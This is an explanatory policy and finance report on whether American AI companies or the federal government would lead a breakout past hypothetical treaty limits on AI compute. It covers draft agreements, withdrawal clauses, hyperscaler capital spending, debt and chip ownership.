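# Would companies or the federal government lead a United States AI breakout?

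## What is an AI breakout, and what would it mean for companies to lead one?

An AI breakout is a country's rapid move, in the open or in secret, past limits on AI development that it had earlier accepted, to gain a lead over other countries. No treaty in force sets such limits, but researchers have drafted several that would. Most of the drafts limit compute, meaning the computing power used to train or run AI systems and the chips that supply it. If such a treaty took effect and its limits later lapsed, American developers could train much larger systems than before. Someone would have to pay for that surge, supply the chips and give the order to begin. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the companies that build data centers on the largest scale (known as hyperscalers), could do this with their own money, as could xAI, now part of SpaceX. A federal program, meaning an AI development effort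 that the US government funds and directs regardless of who does the work, could also do it.

Whether companies or the government led a breakout would affect how much control Washington kept. The government has legal powers to make companies produce or prioritize goods, disclose information, stop an activity or hand over property. The best-known source of these powers is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defense orders ahead of civilian ones and demand information from industry. If companies were already building quickly with their own capital, an order to build faster would add little, but an order to slow down or keep information secret might become more important.

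### Why the proposals limit compute

AI systems improve because developers train them on more chips and because researchers find better algorithms. Governments can count chips far more easily than they can track new algorithms. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that inspectors could verify a limit on training because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and a frontier system takes thousands of them. The paper includes the full text of a draft agreement. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans.

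The draft measures training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. The ceiling is low enough that it would have outlawed both the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip; sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.) Inside monitored facilities, owners may keep using their chips for inference, the running of finished models for customers, and much of the same hardware can also be used for training.

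A compute cap alone would not stop AI progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the cap would achieve what now takes 243 times as much computation. They therefore add a ban on some research. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on training compute alone and accepts that AI would keep improving under it. When that cap ended, developers would have several years of better methods that they had never tried at full scale.

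In Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China instead strike a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040 (summarized in Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026). Inspectors find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed to the plan, existing companies would keep training the models in monitored data centers, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. Total compute keeps growing throughout.

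All of this is still only a proposal, and Scher and colleagues say outright that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that even this agreement was brief and non-binding. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would leave red lines and restrictions on releasing models out of the two countries' talks until gradual confidence-building had restored some trust, and a binding cap on compute would go well beyond those measures.

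### Breakout time

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Scher and colleagues apply the term to AI, defining breakout time as the time between a group's first attempt to create a superintelligence and its success. For a treaty that might seek to prevent some lesser capability, breakout time can be defined more broadly as the time from a country's decision to break out until it has a capability that the treaty's limits were meant to prevent.

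Breakout time depends largely on chips. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to notice. They decided against this because monitoring seemed feasible to them and they wanted people to keep the AI services they already have. They acknowledge that this choice shortens the breakout time.

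Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. Gan, an economist, models a pause during which installed compute doubles every six months but nobody trains a more capable system. In his example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.74 months because it would have so many more chips. The other side would then have less time to respond, so deterring a secret advance would take more monitoring, and from about month 19 the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from cooperating. Gan took several inputs from a scenario and assumed the rest, including what each government has to gain, so the dates are illustrative. The mechanism is plausible wherever a treaty lets the stock of chips grow. His calculation is less informative about a breakout by the leading country, which is the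 American case, because he assumes a fixed window of 12 months for it.

### How the limits could lapse

A treaty's limits can end because the treaty expires, a country lawfully withdraws after giving notice, or the treaty collapses. The proposals treat these cases very differently, which affects who would be ready to act.

When an agreement expires, everyone knows the date in advance. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new international organization works out the conditions for safely loosening the cap. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. He warns that under any fixed term, developers confident that the parties would not renew could spend the remaining time preparing for a larger effort, and interested groups would have an obvious moment to press governments for the outcome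 they wanted. Expiry is probably the kind of lapse that suits companies best, because they could sign contracts for power, buildings and chips against a known deadline, as far as the treaty allowed, without waiting for a decision from Washington.

Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw, after giving notice, if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Scher and colleagues use this clause in an agreement of unlimited duration and require 12 months' notice, but they add conditions that go beyond any precedent they could find. During those 12 months, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must surrender its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to approved control or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, the remaining members may still sabotage or bomb a project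 that they credibly believe is aiming at superintelligence.

If the United States honored those terms, neither the hyperscalers nor a federal program would have chips left to train on, so an American breakout would in practice mean violating the agreement. Scher and colleagues do not claim that the clause would restrain a determined government. They cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons program despite sanctions.

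Finke reasons differently and proposes four months' notice. He imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data center for them. The members need to be free of the cap soon enough to stay ahead. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data center is 12 months, while the fastest completed buildout of a frontier facility took around four. Finke uses the shorter figure as his notice period. It falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements, so it is short but not unusually so. He concedes that faster construction, or monitoring good enough to spot the outsider's plans early, would change the calculation. If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, he would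 leave out the withdrawal clause.

So the two notice periods serve nearly opposite purposes. Scher and colleagues want a year in which to disarm the state that is leaving, and Finke wants the state that is leaving to be back in the race before a newcomer can overtake it. An American government that gave notice under Finke's terms would keep every chip in the country, and four months later the companies that owned those chips could use them without a limit. (Who in Washington may lawfully give such notice is a separate question.)

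The deal could collapse at any time. If one side cheated or stopped complying and the other followed, the limits would no longer hold, even if they remained in the text. Plan A tries to prevent this by making collapse ruinous. In an interview summarized in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explains that if the deal broke down, the two sides would lose the compute they had added since signing, for example through kill switches controlled by the rival. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need a regular encrypted message from China to keep running. Chinese data centers would be in Canada on the same terms.

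Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique sympathetic to the plan overall, doubts that governments would go through with destroying each other's data centers. If the United States defected, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or leave both standing and race. Destruction would cause immediate and enormous economic losses, and it might not help China, since the Americans could already have copied their models and methods to safety. A president or party leader who hesitated for a few days might also act too late. If neither government acted, the chips would survive, along with any algorithms the deal had kept developers from using, and the breakout would go faster than if nobody had signed a deal. Another critic, in *AI 2040*, objects that Plan A explains in detail how each side could monitor and destroy the other's compute but has no real procedures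 for making decisions. If that is right, the two sides would have few ways to settle an ordinary dispute before the deal broke down.

Past agreements have seldom ended in just one of these ways. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019 and accused Russia of violating it. A government that fears an agreement will collapse may well give notice of withdrawal, and companies that see relations getting worse may begin to prepare years before the agreement formally ends.

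### What leading means

Leading a breakout can mean paying for it, owning the chips, deciding to start a training run, or controlling the timing and the information. Companies might lead in some of these ways and the government in others.

A company can do much of the work on a project that the government leads, as the wartime atomic bomb project shows. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, and ran it from day to day for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the federal government paid for the plant and owned it, and the Army set the schedule and enforced the secrecy.

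Suppose the government hired an AI company to train a model under a similar contract, and the company used its own data centers. Taxpayers would pay, and officials would decide when training began. The company would still own the chips and could use them for its own models once the contract ended. Its engineers would also be the first to know how the training was going and what the model could do, unless the contract put federal staff beside them. This would be a government breakout if judged by who pays, but not if judged by who owns the chips. If judged by who learns the results first, the answer would depend on contract clauses that outsiders would probably never read. Plan A divides the roles differently, with companies training the models and two governments deciding how capable those models may become.

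These distinctions matter because each kind of leadership gives a different kind of control. A government that funds the work can threaten to withdraw its money, but that threat has no force against a company spending its own. A company that owns enough chips can start a run without an appropriation, though it may still need permission. Whoever first learns that a run has succeeded gains time to use the result, hide it or warn others.

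If companies led a breakout, they would finance the surge from revenue and borrowing, own most of the chips, and start training runs on their own judgment. Washington would know roughly what they chose to tell it. Scher and colleagues expect something like this even without a treaty. They think that if nothing changes, a private company, possibly in partnership with government agencies, will probably build the first superintelligence, with minimal public oversight and perhaps one to ten people in control. They assert this in answer to an objection and don't argue it at length, so it is little more than an informed expectation. Better evidence would be private spending that far exceeds federal AI budgets and that companies could sustain through years of capped training. The case would also be stronger if the usable chips were in company data centers on the day of the lapse, and if officials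 had a record of bargaining with AI companies when they could have given orders.

The government-led hypothesis starts from the fact that governments sign and leave treaties. A treaty's collapse would probably come during a crisis with China, when a president has the strongest reasons to take charge. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities likely do not exist now, but that this may change as governments come to see what is at stake. Signs of a government lead would include appropriations on the scale of the companies' own investment, large data centers under federal ownership or exclusive federal control, and compulsory orders that companies had obeyed.

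Many people will first guess that the two would share the lead, with companies supplying the money and chips while the government decides when the limits end and has some say over security and release. Evidence for this would include contracts that gave officials access to models before release, or a company's decision to delay a training run at the government's request. But almost any outcome will fit this hypothesis unless its supporters specify who gets which role. One testable version, for instance, is that companies fund the work and own the chips, while the government can delay a training run or keep one secret. That version would be wrong if a company went ahead over a federal objection without consequences, or if the government took over the chips.

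## How much are the companies spending, and can they keep it up?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips, warehouses and other long-lasting assets, known as capital spending or capex. If companies led a breakout, most of the money would have to come from budgets like these, so it matters whether they would survive a recession, a market panic or a crisis with China.

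The four companies' spending has nearly tripled in two years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. In 2025 they spent about $400 billion. Epoch AI gives about $110 billion for Microsoft, about $90 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta, and Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. Amazon's purchases of property and equipment rose by $50.7 billion that year, which implies it spent roughly $75 billion in 2024. Amazon attributes the increase mainly to AI.

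The table gives capital spending in billions of dollars. The 2026 figures come from Fitzgerald, who estimated Microsoft's January number himself.

| Company | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | 2026 guidance as of January | 2026 guidance as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 125 | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | about 90 | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 110 | 45.2 | 140 or more | 170 |
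| Meta | 72 | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | about 400 | 210 | about 640 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July figure because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The guidance for 2027 does not yet include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Google expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027, unless the industry agrees to slow down.

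### SpaceX and xAI

xAI, which Elon Musk founded, no longer has a budget of its own. Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX merged with it in February 2026 in a deal worth $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026), and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. xAI's data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, known as Colossus, now belong to a company that also earns money from satellite internet and rocket launches.

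The Financial Times puts SpaceX's capital spending at $88.1 billion for 2026 and its planned spending for 2027 at $278 billion, according to Finance.ua. SpaceX's published results are consistent with the 2026 figure. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that the company spent $19.6 billion in the third quarter, including $16.4 billion on AI. Its finance chief expects it to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth, according to Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion*. To reach $88.1 billion, SpaceX would have had to spend about $29 billion to $34 billion in the first half, slightly less per quarter than in the third.

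The results do not settle the 2027 number in the same way. In October SpaceX set a target of at least 13 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027, up from 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that tracks the company's promises, puts the cost of that target at $225 billion or more in 2027. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, a stockbroker's note, estimates that a gigawatt costs $30 billion to $50 billion, so the ten gigawatts that SpaceX wants to add in 2027 would cost at least $300 billion. A plan for $278 billion therefore roughly matches the target, but SpaceX does not have the money yet. It held $51.0 billion in net cash at the end of September, after an outflow of $10.0 billion in the quarter. Hargreaves Lansdown expects it to need more cash within six months and doubts whether any company could find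 the land, power and chips for ten gigawatts in a year. SpaceX has kept announcing projects anyway. In November it added campuses in Texas and Arizona costing more than $74 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Commits $74B To New AI Campuses*.

Most of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from renting out computing capacity, mainly to Google and the AI developers Anthropic and Reflection AI. Sriram says the business is more like a cloud provider than an AI laboratory. In a breakout, Musk could keep the capacity for his own models, but he would lose the income that helps pay for it.

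### What the spending figures leave out

Capex totals are a poor guide to how much AI computing the companies are adding in the United States, because some of the money goes abroad. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the hyperscalers' capital spending takes place in the United States when it estimates American investment in networking equipment. If that share held for the four companies' total 2026 guidance, they would spend about $510 billion at home. An American company could still train a model in a foreign data center, but only if the host government allowed it.

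Some of the money also has little to do with AI, but the companies do not publish separate AI figures. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or about 65%, and much of the remainder went into the retail business. AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases. Google put the vast majority of the quarter's spending into technical infrastructure, and about 65% of that went to servers and networking equipment. Google expects this equipment to last six years and its data centers to last between seven and forty.

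Leases have the opposite effect. The Financial Times counts $207 billion for the four companies in the third quarter, while Fitzgerald counts $210 billion, and nearly the whole difference comes from Amazon. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accounting rules treat much like purchases. Neither total includes data centers that the companies have promised to rent but that developers are still building. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Google reported that at the end of September it had $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and similar obligations, and $924 billion in commitments to future purchases.

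Finally, higher prices account for part of the increase in spending. Buyers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that suppliers can make in 2027 and 2028, according to an analysis by the credit rating agency Moody's, summarized in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Moody's also expects construction in the United States to be slower and more expensive than planned. But chips keep improving, so a dollar spent on servers buys more computation each year. Epoch notes that real investment in computers has therefore grown faster than dollar spending on them, while real investment in buildings has grown more slowly than dollar spending.

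A better measure for the United States alone is AI investment as a share of GDP. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Epoch adds Census figures for data center construction, its own estimate for networking equipment, and business purchases of computers above the 2015–2022 trend. The last part is the most doubtful. Some of the extra computers may have nothing to do with AI, which would make the estimate too high, but companies may also have cut back on other computers to pay for AI servers, which would make it too low. With GDP at around $31 trillion, 1.4% is about $430 billion a year. This figure is broader than the hyperscalers' capex because it includes other investors, and it is the fairest one to compare with a federal program such as Apollo.

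### Who owns the chips

On the day a treaty's limits lapsed, the chips already in place would matter more than that year's budget. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of all the AI compute that chipmakers have sold since 2022. Around three-quarters of Google's capacity comes from chips it designed itself.

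Epoch AI gives no comparable total for governments. The other 29% includes Chinese companies, xAI, ordinary businesses, research bodies such as the American national laboratories, and smaller cloud providers that specialize in AI, among other owners, so all the world's governments together must own well under 29%. Projects that the chipmaker Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which governments outside the United States support in their national interest, add little to the government share. They made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch finds that companies appear to own most of them.

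*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is somewhat older but offers the most direct comparison of public and private ownership, with data on 500 large AI systems around the world. Companies owned 40% of the total computing performance in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, at the federal Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000. Private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year over the period and public capacity grew 1.8-fold, according to Epoch AI. If both rates had continued for one more year, the public share would have dropped to about 14% by early 2026.

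The federal government's share is smaller than any of these figures, because the public sector here includes universities and every other country's government. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and its gaps probably make the public share look larger than it is. Pilz and colleagues rely largely on public announcements, and they say that Google hardly publicizes its own chips. The dataset would also miss a secret government system, but such a system would have to be enormous to change the overall balance.

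Companies also don't always own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, and others own the vast majority of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Before its merger, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to developing AI that owned most of its compute. Outside investors sometimes own part of a data center, and owners may use one as collateral for a loan. A breakout by the companies would therefore require AI developers and their compute suppliers to agree, except where one company both develops AI and supplies the compute, as Google does.

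### How they pay for it

Peters writes in *استمرار التشاؤم تجاه أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي غير مبرر*, a Financial Times column in Arabic translation, that the largest companies paid for data centers mostly from cash reserves in the first year of the boom but have borrowed more and more over the past two years. They have borrowed because their free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, has fallen. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and minus $45.2 billion a year later, by the Financial Times' count, though the separate company figures add up to minus $44.7 billion. Meta's free cash flow was negative for the first time since it went public in 2012.

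Amazon's free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. It was minus $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June 2026 and minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Google's was minus $9.1 billion for the quarter, but its position is a little better than that suggests because the figure also reflects a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. The four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months was $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier.

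Lenders have made up the difference. Moody's looked at the four companies plus Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud provider, which together had $644 billion in cash flow after dividends in the twelve months to June. The six will probably spend more than $800 billion in 2026. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion in investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24, which also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that their debt will grow by $400 billion in 2027. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion in securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion with backing from Nvidia and two other chip suppliers.

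The companies can afford this for now. The five hyperscalers had about $770 billion in adjusted debt in mid-2026, little more than one year's cash flow, and Moody's thinks most of them could take on more. A larger worry is the additional $2.8 trillion they have committed to pay later, most of which isn't counted in that debt. It includes about $1 trillion in data center leases that have not started. Banks, private credit funds and other investors who finance the buildings now bear more of the risk, and they can stop lending even if the companies remain solvent.

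### What investors think of it

Share prices in October and November showed how much the spending worries some investors. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published their third-quarter results. Alphabet lost $500 billion as its shares fell by almost 13% in a day, its worst on record. Amazon fell by about 7%. Its capex was $77.3 billion by one measure, when analysts had expected $58.7 billion, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Despite cloud boom, Amazon's stock falls on disappointing earnings and revenue miss*. Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, rose by about 4%.

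This is limited evidence, because Alphabet's search business had also slowed sharply and its profits missed forecasts, while Amazon gave a weak outlook for holiday sales. Neither company changed its spending plans for the year, but both announced those plans before the worst of the selling. Their 2027 budgets will be the first proper test of whether lower share prices restrain their spending.

The Democrats' sweep of the midterm elections in November caused the next fall, with a fund that tracks chip companies losing over 6% in a morning, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Dan Ives Sees Cash Flow Rebound In MSFT, META, GOOGL, AMZN*. Dan Ives, an analyst known for his optimism about technology shares, warned that investors might become less patient and that 10% of planned data centers might never be built. Many communities object to the strain that data centers put on electricity and water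 supplies, and Peters expects the election to delay some projects and attach conditions to others.

Even so, forecasters still expect spending to rise in 2027. Their totals differ mainly because they count different companies:

- Moody's expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion.
- Bank of America's estimate for the hyperscalers goes as high as $1.163 trillion, which would leave them with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion.
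- S&P Global Ratings expects AI infrastructure investment to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027, in research that covers the five and SpaceX, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*.
- The research firm TrendForce forecasts over $1.5 trillion for nine companies, four of them Chinese, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

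Analysts agree less about how long the growth will last. Ives now thinks it will peak in 2027, at least a year earlier than he used to expect, and that the four companies' free cash flow will start to recover in the second half of that year. JPMorgan Private Bank also expects cash flow to reach its low in 2027, and to turn positive in 2028. Both forecasts assume that spending grows more slowly while revenue keeps rising. That may be good for shareholders, but the fastest part of the buildout would then end well before any treaty signed in the next few years expired.

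### Why the money could disappear when Washington wanted it

Companies build data centers because they expect customers to pay for them and investors to wait for the profits. In an ordinary boom, companies and the government both want more data centers. But if a treaty collapsed during a crisis with China, share prices would probably fall, lenders would demand higher interest, and businesses worried about a recession might put off their AI projects. Companies could then have good reasons to delay construction just when the government, fearing that another country would get ahead, wanted more of it.

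Such fears have already spread on a small scale. South Korea's main share index fell 7.57% on October 15 as Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make much of the memory in AI systems, lost value. IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026) reports that investors were worried about American inflation and whether AI investment could continue. Nothing had gone wrong with the technology. Moody's warns that if cash flow continues to lag behind investment, higher borrowing costs could eventually curb spending, especially at companies with less room in their budgets. Oracle and SpaceX would likely be affected before Microsoft.

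The companies also depend on one another. Amazon's net income in the second quarter of 2026 was $62.6 billion, but that included $53.4 billion in pre-tax gains, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google and SpaceX. If investors lost confidence in Anthropic, all three could lose rent, and Amazon would also have to write down its investment. Some of the rental contracts may be easy to leave. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month until 2029, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to Heffernan's *SpaceX*, which cites another financial site.

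The companies reply that demand already exceeds what they can supply. According to Peters, the big cloud companies' backlogs of work contracted for but not yet delivered grew by more than 140% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39% and Microsoft's Azure revenue by 48%, while Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and said of the cost, "We can fund this plan." Epoch's research gives the companies' case some independent support. In August, it examined how Anthropic was paying for its expansion and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute.

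This is a good answer to the charge that nobody wants the data centers, because customers are already paying growing amounts for them. It is a weaker answer to the worry about timing, because a backlog is a promise to pay, and AI developers that rely on investors would struggle to keep that promise in the kind of panic that would also hurt the hyperscalers. Demand in 2026 also comes from a market without a cap, so it can't show what customers would want after years under one.

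Still, the companies' spending could fall a long way and remain very large. The four would have to cut their 2026 budgets by about 45% to return to their 2025 spending of about $400 billion. They could not cut that far quickly, because they have already signed contracts for much of what they will buy. Google's purchase commitments alone are more than four times its capital spending for 2026. A panic would be more likely to keep the companies from expanding as fast as Washington wanted than to stop them from building, and they would still have all the chips they had already bought.

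## What would the companies hold when the limits lapsed, and how fast could they use it?

The hyperscalers set their 2026 budgets for a market in which anyone may train a model of any size. A treaty would change that market for years before its limits lapsed. Google expects its servers to last six years, so after a ten-year halt nearly every working chip in the country would have been bought under the treaty. Whether companies could lead a breakout would then depend on how much the treaty had allowed them to buy and whether they still had customers.

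Some demand for AI compute would survive almost any treaty. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI frozen at its present abilities would still change the economy about as much as the internet did, though over 20 years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that a great deal of compute is already used outside the leading developers, so a limit on frontier training would not directly affect it. But those developers have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and a treaty that stopped them from training larger models would remove one of their main reasons to add more.

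### Chips gathered into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would let companies keep their chips but control where they are held. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from an international technical body. Broken chips would count as working until that body certified their destruction.

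The largest data centers could probably stay where they are, because a company can declare an existing site. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. If officials took ownership of the chips instead of only ordering a move, the government would start a breakout with its own chips. A million H100s would cost it about $31 billion at the 2025 price.

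Companies would have little reason to expand under this design, even though it sets no ceiling on how many chips a monitored site may hold. Their products would barely improve, because the draft caps new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, limits further training of any model that predates the agreement to 10²³ FLOP, and restricts research into better methods. Chips that developers had used for training would move to serving customers, which would lower the price of inference and make new chips harder to justify. Spending would probably fall below today's budgets, to whatever it took to replace old equipment and keep up with growth in use. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

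The remaining chips could still train models. Inspectors would be the main obstacle, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could check that the code used only approved techniques. To start a forbidden run, a company would have to deceive the inspectors or remove them from the building. Gathering the chips would also make them easier for other countries to disable, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage. If the United States withdrew lawfully, the exit terms would take away the large clusters before any breakout began.

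### Plan A

Under Plan A, companies would have much stronger reasons to build. Astral Codex Ten explains that the two governments would tell chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to make sure that every new chip reached a monitored data center. Meanwhile, AI would become capable enough to do most office work. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries trade compute permits to keep growth to one doubling a year. A company would therefore run out of permits long before it met demand. The scenario puts the probability of anything like Plan A at only 5% to 20%.

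The profits might go to different companies from today's. Developers would have to publish their training methods, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's authors, predicts that this would make frontier AI a commodity business with many suppliers in many countries, like carmaking. A newcomer with enough capital could buy chips and train a competitive model. Developers would also earn less from a technical breakthrough, since rivals could copy it at once. The money would come from selling computing capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already do this, but they would face more competitors than they do now.

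Investors would also have to worry because the plan calls for destroying most of the data centers built since the deal if the deal collapses. The same essay cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If that risk were the same every year and every failure ended in destruction, a server with a six-year life would have about a one in three chance of being destroyed before it wore out. The true risk would be lower, because a deal can degrade without anyone destroying anything. Even so, lenders would want higher interest, faster repayment or a government guarantee. A guarantee would give the federal government part of the risk of a company-owned buildout and some say over it.

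Companies would already be training models in these data centers, so nobody would need to convert them. To break out, a company would need to ignore the capability ceiling and keep its chips running without the regular messages from China that authorize them. For most of the newer chips, it would have to do this in Mongolia.

### A cap on training alone

Of the three designs, Finke's proposal, which caps training compute but not inference, would disturb the companies least and is the most likely to preserve something like their current spending. They would keep their chips at home and could serve as many customers as they liked. Better methods would keep improving the models they could train under the cap, giving customers reasons to buy more. Demand for the largest training clusters would disappear, but much of that hardware could serve customers instead.

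It would also give them the best starting position, provided they could switch inference chips to training. A data center built for inference may lack the fast connections that a single enormous training run needs, so some of the chips would train more slowly or need new networking equipment. But in part of modern training, a model attempts problems and learns from its own answers, and inference hardware does that well.

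A government that wanted to prevent a quick switch would need controls on the hardware. Kokotajlo wants companies to develop kits that would restrict existing data centers to inference. *5 Plan A scenarios*, which sketches other versions of the plan, considers building the controls into each chip. Private companies could then finance and build the capacity, with far less intrusive monitoring and no huge government-run sites. But such chips do not exist yet, and an owner with physical access to one might find a way to disable its controls. Governments might still have to collect the older chips made without them.

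Whoever could unlock the chips would decide when the breakout began. If the locks expired with the treaty, the companies could start training that day. If the companies needed a signal from Washington to unlock the chips, the government could delay even companies it was not paying.

Kokotajlo's proposals for domestic regulation include a milder version of this design. He suggests requiring developers to devote 80% of their compute to customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Companies would then have a strong reason to keep building data centers for customers, since each one would also increase the compute they could use for research. If the rule ended, they could multiply their research compute by up to five without buying anything.

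### The dry-tinder objection

The designs that keep companies investing also give them more compute to race with later. Forethought compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills up with dry wood. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and each generation speeds up the next. The wood is the compute that companies add while governments hold back software progress.

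In the plan's supplement, the world's stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or fivefold, a year from 2030 to 2033. Three years at that rate multiply the stock by roughly 100. A fourth year at that rate, followed by six at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, multiplies it by roughly 100 again, so by 2040 it would be some 10,000 times larger than in 2030. The growth from 2034 is less certain. The supplement gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, so the second increase could be anything from 20-fold to 300-fold.

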